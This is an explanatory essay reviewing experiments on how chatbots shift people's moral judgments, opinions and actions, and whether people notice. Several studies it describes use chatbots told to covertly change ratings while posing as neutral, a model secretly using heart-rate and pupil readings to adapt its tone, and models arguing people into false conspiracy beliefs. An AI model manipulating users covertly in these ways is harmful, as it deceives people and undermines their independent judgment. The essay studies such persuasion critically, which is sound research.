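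The researchers argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling them what they wanted to hear. That is a fair defense of the 1.9 points that remained, but we can't tell from it how much of the other 11 points was a real change of mind that wore off and how much was politeness toward a partner who had just spent 15 minutes making a case.

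## Moving moral judgments

In the political experiments, much of the persuasion came from facts, but a chatbot has few facts to add to a moral dilemma. Researchers who ask whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five also stipulate that the five will otherwise die and that the sacrifice will work. With those facts settled, the chatbot can only argue that one consideration should count for more than another.

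Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, explain why psychologists might or might not expect LLMs to change people's moral judgments. People's moral principles are central to who they are, and many people dislike moral advice from a machine that can't feel anything. But people often resist persuasion because they suspect a hidden motive, and they tend to assume a machine has none.

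### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked in several separate conversations, and some answers argued for the sacrifice while others argued against it. A week later they showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 Americans, crediting it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. Each participant then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone either switches it onto a track where it will kill one person or pushes a large stranger off a bridge to stop it.

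The advice affected judgments in both versions and under both labels. Most people normally object to pushing the stranger, but 63 percent of those ChatGPT advised to push thought it was right, compared with 25 percent of those it advised not to. As planned in advance, the researchers analyzed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. People who remember advice may also have given it more weight, so the gap among all participants may have been smaller.

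ChatGPT's answer changed with the wording of the question, so it gave no evidence about whether the sacrifice was right, but many people followed it anyway. ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on the trolley problem, but newer models are still inconsistent about less famous cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports on 129,156 verdicts from four of them. For 38 percent of the dilemmas, the verdicts stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but flipped when the story was told from a different point of view.

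*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also found, in two studies with 1,925 people, that advice from an AI and from a person influenced decisions about equally. The advice had less influence on decisions that came from negative emotions.

### Five-minute conversations in Hong Kong

Krügel's participants read a transcript and gave one judgment, so the experiment couldn't show how a conversation changes a view or how long the change lasts. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested both with 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. The eight scenarios included a manager promoting a relative who does poor work and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

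Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely) and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and rated the same act again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act. For the other four, a neutral chatbot running on the same model discussed topics such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

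The researchers told the moral chatbot to present itself as neutral and to change the person's rating without saying so. If the person rated an act above 5, it brought up mitigating points, such as the person's motives or whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it emphasized foreseeable harm and the duties that come with a role. If the rating was 5, it picked a direction at random.

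| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for more lenient judgment (same 26) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chat (same 26) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The table covers only the 26 people who were pushed in both directions, because the others rated none of the discussed acts low enough to be pushed toward strictness. Among all 47, the push toward leniency lowered ratings from 7.48 to 6.98, and two weeks later they were at 6.81. Teng and colleagues conclude that the shifts lasted and grew stronger.

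### Ratings that drift to the middle

The chatbot always pushed people toward the midpoint of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway through regression to the mean. The flat average for the neutral chats doesn't rule this out, because it combines acts that people had rated high with acts they had rated low. If the high ratings drifted down and the low ones drifted up, the average would stay at about 5.4.

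Teng and colleagues addressed this problem in a supplementary analysis that split the neutral-chat ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, and the moral chatbot's shifts were larger than the drift in the matching group, so ordinary drift probably doesn't explain the immediate effect. The evidence is better for strictness (p = 0.008) than for leniency (p = 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). People can also remember a number they gave five minutes earlier, which may have kept the neutral-chat ratings artificially steady.

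The drift did appear over the next two weeks. Neutral-chat ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already pushed down stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted and wasn't regression to the mean. But it means that ratings nobody had argued about were moving toward the ones the chatbot had changed, and the significant difference they report is a sign that the gap had narrowed. They don't report the most useful test, which would compare the change from the first rating to the last in both groups.

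The study's overall measure of persuasion has a related flaw. The moral chatbot always pushed toward the middle, and any movement in that direction counts as positive. For the neutral chatbot, rises count as positive and falls as negative, so drift toward the middle largely cancels out. Drift alone could therefore make the moral chatbot look more persuasive at follow-up, where its lead was already statistically weak (p = 0.043).

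The neutral chats also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the act for another five minutes. Meyer and colleagues' participants became less sure of their beliefs after just writing about them, and someone who reconsiders a hasty 8 might settle on 7 whatever the chatbot says. A better design would have assigned the direction at random, so that some people who rated an act at 7 heard arguments for leniency and others for strictness. Since the chatbot never tried to make a harsh judgment harsher, this experiment doesn't show whether it could.

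### Checking the effect sizes

The published effect sizes are very large, from 0.74 to 1.58 right after the conversation and from 1.04 to more than 2 at follow-up, but they don't fit the rest of the statistics. When the same people give ratings twice, researchers can calculate an effect size by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the changes instead of the standard deviation of the ratings. The result equals the test statistic *t* divided by the square root of the number of people, so readers can check one against the other.

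Teng and colleagues appear to have printed standard deviations as effect sizes by mistake in their results for the immorality ratings. For the push toward strictness, the published effect size is 1.576 with 26 people. That would make *t* about 8 and the probability of getting such a result by chance far below one in a million, but the paper gives a probability of 0.001. The figures agree if 1.576 is the standard deviation of the changes. The average change was 1.25 points, so the effect size would be 1.25 ÷ 1.576 = 0.79 and *t* would be about 4, which gives the published probability after correction for the number of comparisons. The same reading reproduces the other probabilities for the immorality ratings.

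On this reading, the push toward strictness had an effect of 0.79 right after the conversation and 0.65 two weeks later, while the push toward leniency went from 0.54 to 0.51. These are respectable effects for a five-minute conversation, but they didn't grow. The published numbers rose because people's individual changes became more varied. The average shifts did get slightly larger over the two weeks, but by amounts that could easily be chance.

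The punishment ratings are another reason for caution. The moral chatbot had a small effect on the overall punishment measure right after the conversation and no detectable effect two weeks later. The researchers point out that they had told the chatbot to change only the immorality ratings. But if a five-minute conversation had altered people's basic moral values, one might expect their views on punishment to change too.

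### Chatbots with a moral theory

Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem of drift by randomly assigning each person to one of two custom versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being. Participants first answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their assigned chatbot before answering it again, and two weeks after that they answered all 20 alone. The analysis included 124 of the 160 people who started.

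Someone who refuses to harm one person to save five might be following a rule or might doubt that the harm is worth it. To separate the two, the researchers used ten dilemmas in which the harm produces a better outcome overall and ten in which it doesn't. A utilitarian should accept the harm only in the first kind, whereas someone who follows a rule against harm should reject it in both. This gives two scores:

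U = (share of harms rejected when they don't pay off) − (share rejected when they do)

D = (share of harms rejected when they do pay off) ÷ (1 − U)

A person who rejects 90 percent of the harmful actions that do more harm than good and 40 percent of those that do more good than harm has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a deontological score of 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so one can rise while the other stays the same.

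The two groups began with nearly identical scores. After the conversations, each group had moved toward its chatbot's theory, and they differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The deontological difference had shrunk by about 40 percent and the utilitarian difference by about a quarter, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight.

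They also take the lasting change as a sign that people had internalized the principles. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so people may have remembered their earlier decisions. New dilemmas would have tested whether they had adopted a principle they could apply elsewhere.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested for effects beyond the dilemmas. This one had a control group that answered without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. The utilitarian chatbot raised the utilitarianism score by 0.67 and left the deontology score about the same. Everyone then rated 11 new policies that their local government might adopt, including mandatory vaccination, limits on gun ownership, legal euthanasia and harsher interrogation of terrorism suspects.

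The researchers report that the deontological chatbot made people more opposed to nearly all of these policies by raising their deontological scores, while the utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. They suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules see a new policy as riskier than leaving things alone. That would explain why people became more opposed to policies from both the left and the right.

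The evidence for this last step is weaker than for the shift in scores. The researchers multiplied the chatbot's effect on the deontological score by how closely that score went with opposition to a policy. The second estimate is only a correlation, because people's scores weren't randomly assigned. People who strongly object to causing harm may have opposed these policies all along, and the product can be statistically significant even if the chatbot left average support for a policy unchanged.

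### Deferring or being convinced

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to find out whether people who follow moral advice defer to the advisor or are convinced by the advisor's reasons. A person defers when she accepts a recommendation because the advisor made it, as when she believes a physicist about a state of matter she has never seen. She is convinced when she looks at the advisor's reasons and judges them to be good. Deferring depends on the advisor being reliable, but a person who assesses the reasons herself can learn even from an advisor she distrusts.

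The two can look identical on a rating scale, so the researchers varied the advisor in two experiments and the reasons in a third. All three used everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point slider between the selfish and the altruistic option.

In the first experiment, 189 British adults read advice for or against the selfish option, credited either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, so the experiment compared the two labels rather than human and AI advice. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The label made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. But with so few participants, the margin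 of error on the difference between the labels was about 11 points either way.

The second experiment gave 490 people reason to think well or badly of a chatbot called AdviceAI. They first asked it for help with problems of their choice. Half got sensible answers, and the other half got useless ones. For example, it told a person whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. AdviceAI then gave both groups the same sensible advice on a dilemma they had already answered.

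Participants rated the useless AdviceAI far lower than the good one, but its advice moved them at least as much. Altruistic advice from the good version moved people about 6 points toward altruism, and selfish advice moved them about 18 points toward selfishness. With the useless version, the shifts were about 11 and 18 points. If people had deferred to the advisor because it had earned their trust, the useless version should have had less influence.

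It was still unclear whether the reasons had convinced them. In the third experiment, 663 people received selfish advice in one of three forms. Some got the usual reasons, and others got only the recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make it equally long. The rest got absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel unappreciated if sold for only $200.

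The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points toward the selfish option, and the version with good reasons didn't move them significantly further. The version with absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way, a backfire that Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted and advise treating with caution. They conclude that people defer to moral advice one answer at a time, as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong.

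The result about good reasons is uncertain. Judging from the published averages, advice with good reasons moved people about 10 points, roughly 3 more than the recommendation alone, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Good reasons may have added nothing or doubled the effect. The reasons were also only a few sentences long, and anyone reading about the laptop can see that $300 is more than $200. An argument that raised something people hadn't thought of might move them more.

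A larger experiment on the bridge dilemma supports their reading. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025; published in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed 1,269 Americans ChatGPT's advice with or without its argument. With the argument, 70 percent of those advised to push the stranger thought pushing was right, compared with 27 percent of those advised against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. The pattern was the same when the advice was credited to a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suspect that any advice gives people an easy way out of a painful choice.

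In the debunking experiments, by contrast, a model that tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence had no measurable effect. Simply contradicting a conspiracy theory doesn't address the reasons people usually have for believing it. But people facing an unfamiliar dilemma may not have a settled view, so a recommendation is enough to sway them.

Deferring to an advisor is reasonable when the advisor is reliable, and most of what anyone knows comes from trusting others. But participants in the second experiment had just seen evidence that their advisor was unreliable, so they lacked good grounds for trusting it. Their judgments moved anyway, and the third experiment suggests that the reasons given contributed little to the change.

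### No agreed answer

These findings describe how people changed their minds, but they don't show whether the new judgments were better. Researchers choose cases on which people disagree. Teng and colleagues tested 80 scenarios on a separate group and kept the eight with ratings near the average, so that judgments could move either way. If a participant's rating of the manager's favoritism rises from 3 to 5, she may have noticed for the first time that it is unfair to the other employees, or the chatbot may have talked her out of a sensible tolerance for a small fault.

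Philosophers also dispute whether a moral judgment improves whenever a person reasons more about it. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar argue that people revise their moral opinions when they notice that they have treated similar cases differently, and that this can lead to moral progress. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* points out that the three papers Campbell and Kumar cite as evidence of such revision all study order effects, in which people judge the same case differently depending on which case they read first. Order effects could make someone's judgments better or worse.

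As with political issues, researchers have no agreed answer to the cases of the manager, the laptop or the stranger on the bridge, so they can't say whether a change in someone's judgment is progress or error.

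## Whether people notice that they have been moved

People who aren't worried about persuasive chatbots often say they would notice if one were persuading them. This assumes that people notice when their minds change, which researchers can test by measuring actual and perceived changes separately.

After someone argues with a chatbot, researchers can measure whether she feels persuaded by asking how convincing it was or how much she learned. They can measure whether her opinion changed by comparing her ratings from before and after. She may also misremember her earlier opinion and think she held the new one all along, which they can detect by asking her to recall her first rating and checking her answer against the record. Finally, she may do something she wouldn't otherwise have done, such as signing a petition, which they can count.

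Most persuasion experiments rely on ratings, which don't require participants to notice anything. The software stores both numbers and does the subtraction for them.

### Forgetting the old opinion

In a 1970 experiment, the psychologists Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own position. Students whose attitudes then moved toward the essay misremembered their old opinion as much the same as their new one, so they didn't notice that they had changed their minds.

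Bem explained this with self-perception theory, which holds that people often work out what they think by looking at what they do. According to the theory, they do this only when their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (quoted in Greenwald, 1975). A student with a vague opinion about an issue may infer her view from the essay she just wrote. Cognitive dissonance theory, the main rival, says that people change an attitude to relieve the discomfort of having acted against it.

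Greenwald explains that the two theories make opposite predictions about people who have their original attitude clearly in mind. Self-perception theory predicts less change, because the student has better evidence of her attitude than the essay, while dissonance theory predicts more, because the conflict between her attitude and her essay is harder to ignore. Writing down an opinion beforehand will therefore help someone see that it has changed, but it may not stop the change.

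These students argued against their own views, and nobody tried to persuade them in conversation. Their experience most resembles that of someone who lets an AI help write her sentences.

### Two chatbots that seemed equally convincing

Teng and colleagues wanted to know whether participants in their Hong Kong experiment noticed that the moral chatbot was trying to change their ratings. After each conversation, participants rated how likable and how convincing the chatbot was. Their ratings of the moral and neutral chatbots did not differ significantly on either question (p = 0.119 for liking, p = 0.434 for convincingness). Teng and colleagues conclude from this that people were unaware of the influence.

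This evidence is indirect, because rating how convincing a chatbot was is different from judging whether it was trying to change your mind or whether you changed your mind. Someone could see exactly what the moral chatbot was doing and still think it argued well. Noticing the attempt might also lower her rating while the good arguments raised it, leaving the average unchanged. The comparison is also odd because the neutral chatbot kept to non-moral subjects, and being convincing in that kind of conversation may mean little more than being pleasant.

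The study also had only 53 participants, too few to show that the two chatbots seemed equally convincing. By a rough calculation from the published test, the moral chatbot could have seemed less convincing by more than a third of a standard deviation. A better test would have asked people what they thought each chatbot was trying to do and how far their own ratings had moved, then compared their answers with the chatbots' actual aims and the recorded changes in ratings.

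The ratings do support the narrower conclusion that asking which chatbot seemed more convincing would have done little to help a participant identify the manipulative one.

### Whose opinion had moved

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) is not about whether people underestimate their own change of mind, although it seems to show that they do. In the experiment, 266 American adults each considered an everyday controversy, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers on their children. A control group read a fixed statement against their own view. The others debated GPT-4o, which started on the opposite side, for at least ten minutes. For about half of the debaters, the model also had personal information such as their age, education and opinions on related subjects.

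Jiang and colleagues report that people perceived the gap between themselves and the AI as closing much less than it did. The questions were about how similar the AI's position was to theirs at the start and at the end. The gap closed mainly because the AI gave way, which its instructions allowed if the person made compelling points, so the result doesn't show that people missed their own persuasion.

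On a five-point scale, the standard chatbot's position moved by an average of 1.19 points. The people debating it changed their answers by 0.87 points, hardly more than the 0.75 points in the control group, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.484). These figures count movement in either direction, so they include random changes in people's answers. The experiment therefore found no clear persuasion that the human participants could have overlooked.

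Even the claim that people underestimated how much the gap closed depends on how one compares the scales. The researchers measured the actual gap on a five-point scale, where it can be at most 4 points, and perceived similarity on a nine-point scale, where it can change by up to 8. With the standard chatbot, the actual gap closed by 1.75 points, or 44 percent of the possible range. Perceived similarity rose by about 3.3 points, or 42 percent, judging from the published estimates.

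On average, people were about right in judging how much the gap between them and the AI had closed. Their estimate looks too small only after subtracting the control group's, because that group reported ending up about a point closer to the AI when the measured gap had not closed at all. The survey also asked how much people's own opinions had changed, but the researchers' analysis of awareness uses the two questions about the gap.

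Participants in the experiment could also mark individual replies as persuasive, and the researchers had GPT-4.1 judge which replies came just before a person shifted position. Among the 73 people whose opinion changed, replies that asked about real organizations or sources came before a shift most often, 83 percent of the time. But people most often marked replies that used personal stories as persuasive, 50 percent of the time. One participant marked such a reply as persuasive but ended up holding their original view more strongly. The model's labels for the types of reply were only moderately accurate when a researcher checked them, so these results only hint that people may misjudge what moves them.

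People may also be wrong about which side the AI took. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found a noticeable discrepancy between the AI's actual stance and the stance participants thought it took. In 19.3 percent of cases, people moved in the opposite direction from the AI. Some of them may have been resisting it, but any who misread its answer might have thought they were following it.

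### Sentences that feel like one's own

People using a writing assistant that suggests how to finish their sentences may have even less reason to suspect influence than people arguing with a chatbot, who can at least tell that they are in an argument.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favor one side. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey about social media, and 500 independent judges rated the opinions in the posts. The assistant's slant affected both the posts and the survey answers. The survey result matters more because people might accept a suggested sentence to save time without believing it, but saving time would not explain the difference in their survey answers.

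According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased or realize it was influencing them. "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers. He said people feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help. The team found a similar effect on a second topic but was still studying what caused it.

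Self-perception theory is one possible explanation. If people infer their opinions partly from what they have written, an assistant that supplies some of the words can influence what they infer. Someone who had given social media little thought might reread a post the assistant helped write and conclude that she is against it. The suggestions could also have raised arguments the writers hadn't considered, as any persuasive text would.

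A study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 extended this to political and social questions, including standardized testing, the death penalty and voting by people with felony convictions. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman calls this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations" and says few people realize it is happening.

The researchers also tried explicitly warning participants about the bias, but Teng and colleagues, who cite the study, report that the biased assistants still shifted attitudes. The warning may have made the shift smaller. Warnings may work better when the AI is openly arguing, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect. Someone who knows that a chatbot is meant to persuade her can question each claim, but an assistant's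 half-finished sentence that roughly matches what she was about to say is harder to question.

### A chatbot with access to people's heart rate

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that compared how persuaded people felt with how much their opinions changed, before and after they learned about a hidden technique. The 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of 6 to 8 minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the software sent the sensor readings to the model with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the readings. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

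Before they learned about it, participants rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole session, opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing, compared with 12 of 46 without. (The researchers left out three conversations in which the person had started out neutral.)

After the disclosure, people rated the chatbot an estimated 1.57 points less persuasive, but their opinions moved about as much as before. If this is right, learning about the technique did not protect them from the chatbot's influence. One participant knew about the sensing by then but said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

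Even with sensing, people on average rated the chatbot's persuasiveness below the middle of the scale, yet more than half of these conversations ended with the person's opinion closer to the chatbot's position. Some of this movement may be regression to the mean, which would have pulled ratings toward the chatbot's side because participants had chosen topics on which they held a clear position. But regression can't easily explain the difference between conversations with and without sensing.

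The disclosure always came at the same point in the session, so fatigue or a change of topic could also have lowered the persuasiveness ratings, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Twenty-four people are far too few to show that disclosure had no effect on opinions. It is also unclear whether the model used the readings well. With sensing on, it asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, and that style alone may have been more persuasive.

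### Saying yes without changing one's mind

People can also feel persuaded, or say they were, when their opinion has hardly changed. Another participant in the headset study thought the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but didn't change position, "because I already had a very strong opinion." This is close to Scott Alexander's recommendation to admit that an argument is good and keep one's opinion anyway.

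People may also find an argument persuasive because they already agree with it. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants rated a model that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but moved further toward a model that opposed it. Part of the reason is probably that people who already agree have less room to move in the model's direction. (The margins of error printed beside the results for opinion change don't match them, apparently because of misplaced minus signs, so the direction is safer to rely on than the exact size.)

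How persuaded people feel sometimes matches how persuaded they are. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers warned some people that ChatGPT was biased toward the other party. Those people found it less persuasive, and it did persuade them less. So people have some sense of how much they are being persuaded, but it isn't accurate enough to rely on as a warning.

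Ratings can mislead too. Demand effects are hard to measure because a participant who is only being polite gives the same answer as one who has changed her mind.

In Costello and colleagues' standard debunking procedure, people write out the evidence for a theory just before they first rate their belief in it. Writing it out might raise that rating for a few minutes, and the later drop would then be partly an effect of the measurement. In one version, the researchers therefore asked for the rating before the evidence, and belief still fell.

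It also fell when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. But this is an imperfect test for demand effects, because the announcement both tells people which answer the researchers have in mind and gives them a reason to resist, and these two effects could offset each other. The warning without arguments that Rabb and colleagues tested is a better guide. It produced roughly 4 of the 13 points that a full conversation did, so a noticeable part of a debunking effect could be people giving the answer they know someone wants.

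Follow-up ratings only partly help to separate politeness from real change. A rating that stays lower for months is unlikely to reflect politeness, since few people would keep up a polite answer for that long. A rating that returns to its starting point could reflect either politeness or a real change that wore off. More than half of the effect on political views that Hackenburg and colleagues measured was gone after a month. Someone who correctly felt persuaded on the day may therefore still have been wrong about how she would see the issue a year later.

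### Signing a petition

Signing a petition is harder to fake than a rating. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In conversations lasting about seven minutes, models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. Anyone who agreed then had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and click a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, and compared them with a control group that had talked to an AI about something non-political.

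The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first experiment, they also made people 11.3 points more likely to keep a donation with the organization behind the petition instead of switching it to another charity. But people gave the organization only 8 pence more of their own bonus and did slightly more of a tedious clicking task to raise money for it. The effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

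Attitudes moved much less. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organization by 0.18. The researchers found no sign that the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most also got the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the 8 persuasion strategies in the second.

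People also reported how much they had learned from the conversation. In the second experiment, strategies that made people feel they had learned more changed attitudes more (r = 0.85) but did not get more signatures (r = −0.16). The correlations in the first experiment were nearly the same (0.87 and −0.15).

These correlations compare versions of the conversation, so they don't show whether people who felt they had learned a lot were more likely to sign than people who didn't. They are also very imprecise. With only 8 strategies, a measured correlation of −0.16 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6. The strategies also got similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation for anything to correlate with. The researchers are right to say that they found no evidence of a link, but they haven't shown that there is none.

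The results for the information strategy are better evidence that persuading people works differently from getting them to act. In the first experiment, telling the model to focus on facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it was no better at getting signatures. In the second, it got the fewest signatures of any strategy, raising the rate by 16.2 percentage points. Getting people to plan how they would act raised the rate by 21.2 points, and a prompt that combined all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

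A further analysis suggests why. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, but got signatures mostly from people who did. A woman who already opposes nuclear weapons may finish the chat thinking, correctly, that it taught her nothing and didn't change her mind, but she may have signed a petition she would not otherwise have signed.

The bunking experiments found the opposite mismatch. People's belief in a conspiracy theory rose while their mock social media posts hardly changed, so neither belief nor behavior can be used to measure the other.

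Some people may have signed only because an AI had just asked them to during a paid study. This would be a serious problem for a rating, which is meant to measure what the person thinks. It matters less for a petition, since the organization gets the signature and email address either way. But signing takes little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the results extend to higher-stakes decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated. They also caution that people outside a paid study may not talk to a persuasive AI for seven minutes.

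### Writing the rating down first

Expecting to notice manipulation is a poor safeguard, because people may not feel manipulated when their opinions shift and may feel manipulated when their opinions stay the same. A better safeguard is to do what the experimenters do and write down a rating of a statement before the conversation, then rate it again afterwards without looking at the first number. This doesn't depend on noticing anything during the conversation or on remembering correctly what one used to think.

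It works only if ratings are fairly stable when nobody is trying to change them, and over short periods they seem to be. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, included a control group that didn't talk to a model. The group's first and second ratings correlated at 0.94, so people who started with stronger opinions than others nearly always ended with stronger ones.

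Single ratings still vary somewhat. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two ratings, individual changes would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. A person who moves from 60 to 55 after a chat learns little about whether it affected her, but if she moves from 60 to 35, the chat is the most likely reason. Ratings also change for unrelated reasons over weeks or months, so the second rating should come soon after the chat.

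Rating a belief before a conversation doesn't prevent persuasion. Participants in the debunking and bunking experiments all did this minutes beforehand, and their beliefs still changed. The rating can show that a belief has changed but not whether the change was justified, since a person who has dropped a false theory and one who has adopted one may both see a change of 13 points.

Comparing ratings from before and after a conversation also misses changes in views that people don't think to rate, and changes in what they do. Few people would write down their view of the death penalty before using an assistant that autocompletes their sentences about it. A supporter whom a chatbot talks into signing a petition may give the same rating before and after. To notice changes in their actions, people can record a plan, such as how much money they intend to give and to whom, before talking to a chatbot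 that might ask for more.

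## What an unrefuted argument is worth when its source can argue either side

A written rating can show someone that a conversation moved her 13 points, but whether she should have moved depends on how much the argument was worth as evidence. Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare how likely a claim is to be true with how likely it is to be false. An even chance is odds of 1 to 1, and an 80 percent chance is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

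odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 4 turns even odds into 4 to 1. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worth nothing because it leaves the odds unchanged.

After arguing with a chatbot, a person's evidence is that they met an argument for a claim and could not refute it. Scott Alexander says he keeps his opinion anyway because, in some fields, this is about as likely to happen when the claim is false as when it is true. The bunking experiments allow rough estimates of these likelihoods.

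### Two ways an argument can be informative

Before a person can meet an unrefuted argument, a source has to argue for the claim, and she has to fail to find a fault. The likelihood ratio is therefore the product of two ratios:

likelihood ratio = (chance that the source argues for the claim if it is true ÷ chance if it is false) × (chance that she finds no fault if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

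Suppose a chatbot's operator tosses a coin to decide which side of each claim it argues, and a reader can't fault 60 percent of its arguments on either side. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, the chatbot argues on average for 50 of each, and the reader can't fault its arguments for 30 true claims and 30 false ones. True claims are as common among those 60 as among the original 200, so she learns nothing about whether a claim is true from being unable to refute the argument for it. A more persuasive chatbot would raise both 30s by the same amount.

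A company that has its chatbot argue for whatever sells the product has chosen a side without regard to the truth, just as it would have by flipping a coin.

She can learn from the chatbot if either ratio is above 1. If it rarely argues for false claims, the side it chooses is evidence, even if she can't judge arguments. If it will argue for anything, she learns only if she can find flaws in a larger share of its arguments for false claims than of its arguments for true ones.

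### Three calculations from the bunking data

The calculations below start from even odds that the AI is on the true side, as in the bunking experiments, where the software assigned sides at random. They treat debunking as arguing for the truth and bunking as arguing for a falsehood, since nearly all of the participants' theories were false.

In Study 1, the model argued for its assigned side almost every time, and it shifted beliefs by about the same amount on average whichever side it argued. If the size of a shift reflects how hard people found the argument to resist, then people are about as likely to be given an argument for a claim, and to find it hard to resist, when the claim is false as when it is true, so even odds stay even. Someone who knew only that her belief had shifted by the average amount would have no reason to think it had shifted in the right direction.

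People who move further aren't necessarily better judges. Pooling all four of their studies, Costello and colleagues estimated that the gap between the effects of bunking and debunking was 17.5 points for the quarter of participants who were hardest to move and 39.1 points for the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more moved more readily in both directions.

Two groups can have the same average shift and still differ in how many people shift a lot. In Study 1, 16 percent of the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the model's direction, compared with 7 percent of the bunking group. A shift that large was 16 ÷ 7 = 2.3 times as likely when the model was arguing for the truth. If the chance that the AI was right is 50 percent beforehand, seeing such a shift raises it to about 70 percent. For everyone else, the ratio is 84 ÷ 93 = 0.9, and the chance falls slightly, to 47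 percent.

The 70 percent is uncertain. With roughly 546 people in each group, the true ratio could be from about 1.6 to 3.3, or a chance of 61 to 77 percent. The researchers also noticed the difference only after seeing the data, though it appeared again in Study 4. Among people whose starting rating left room for a 40-point shift, the shares are about 18 and 10 percent, and the chance is 64 percent.

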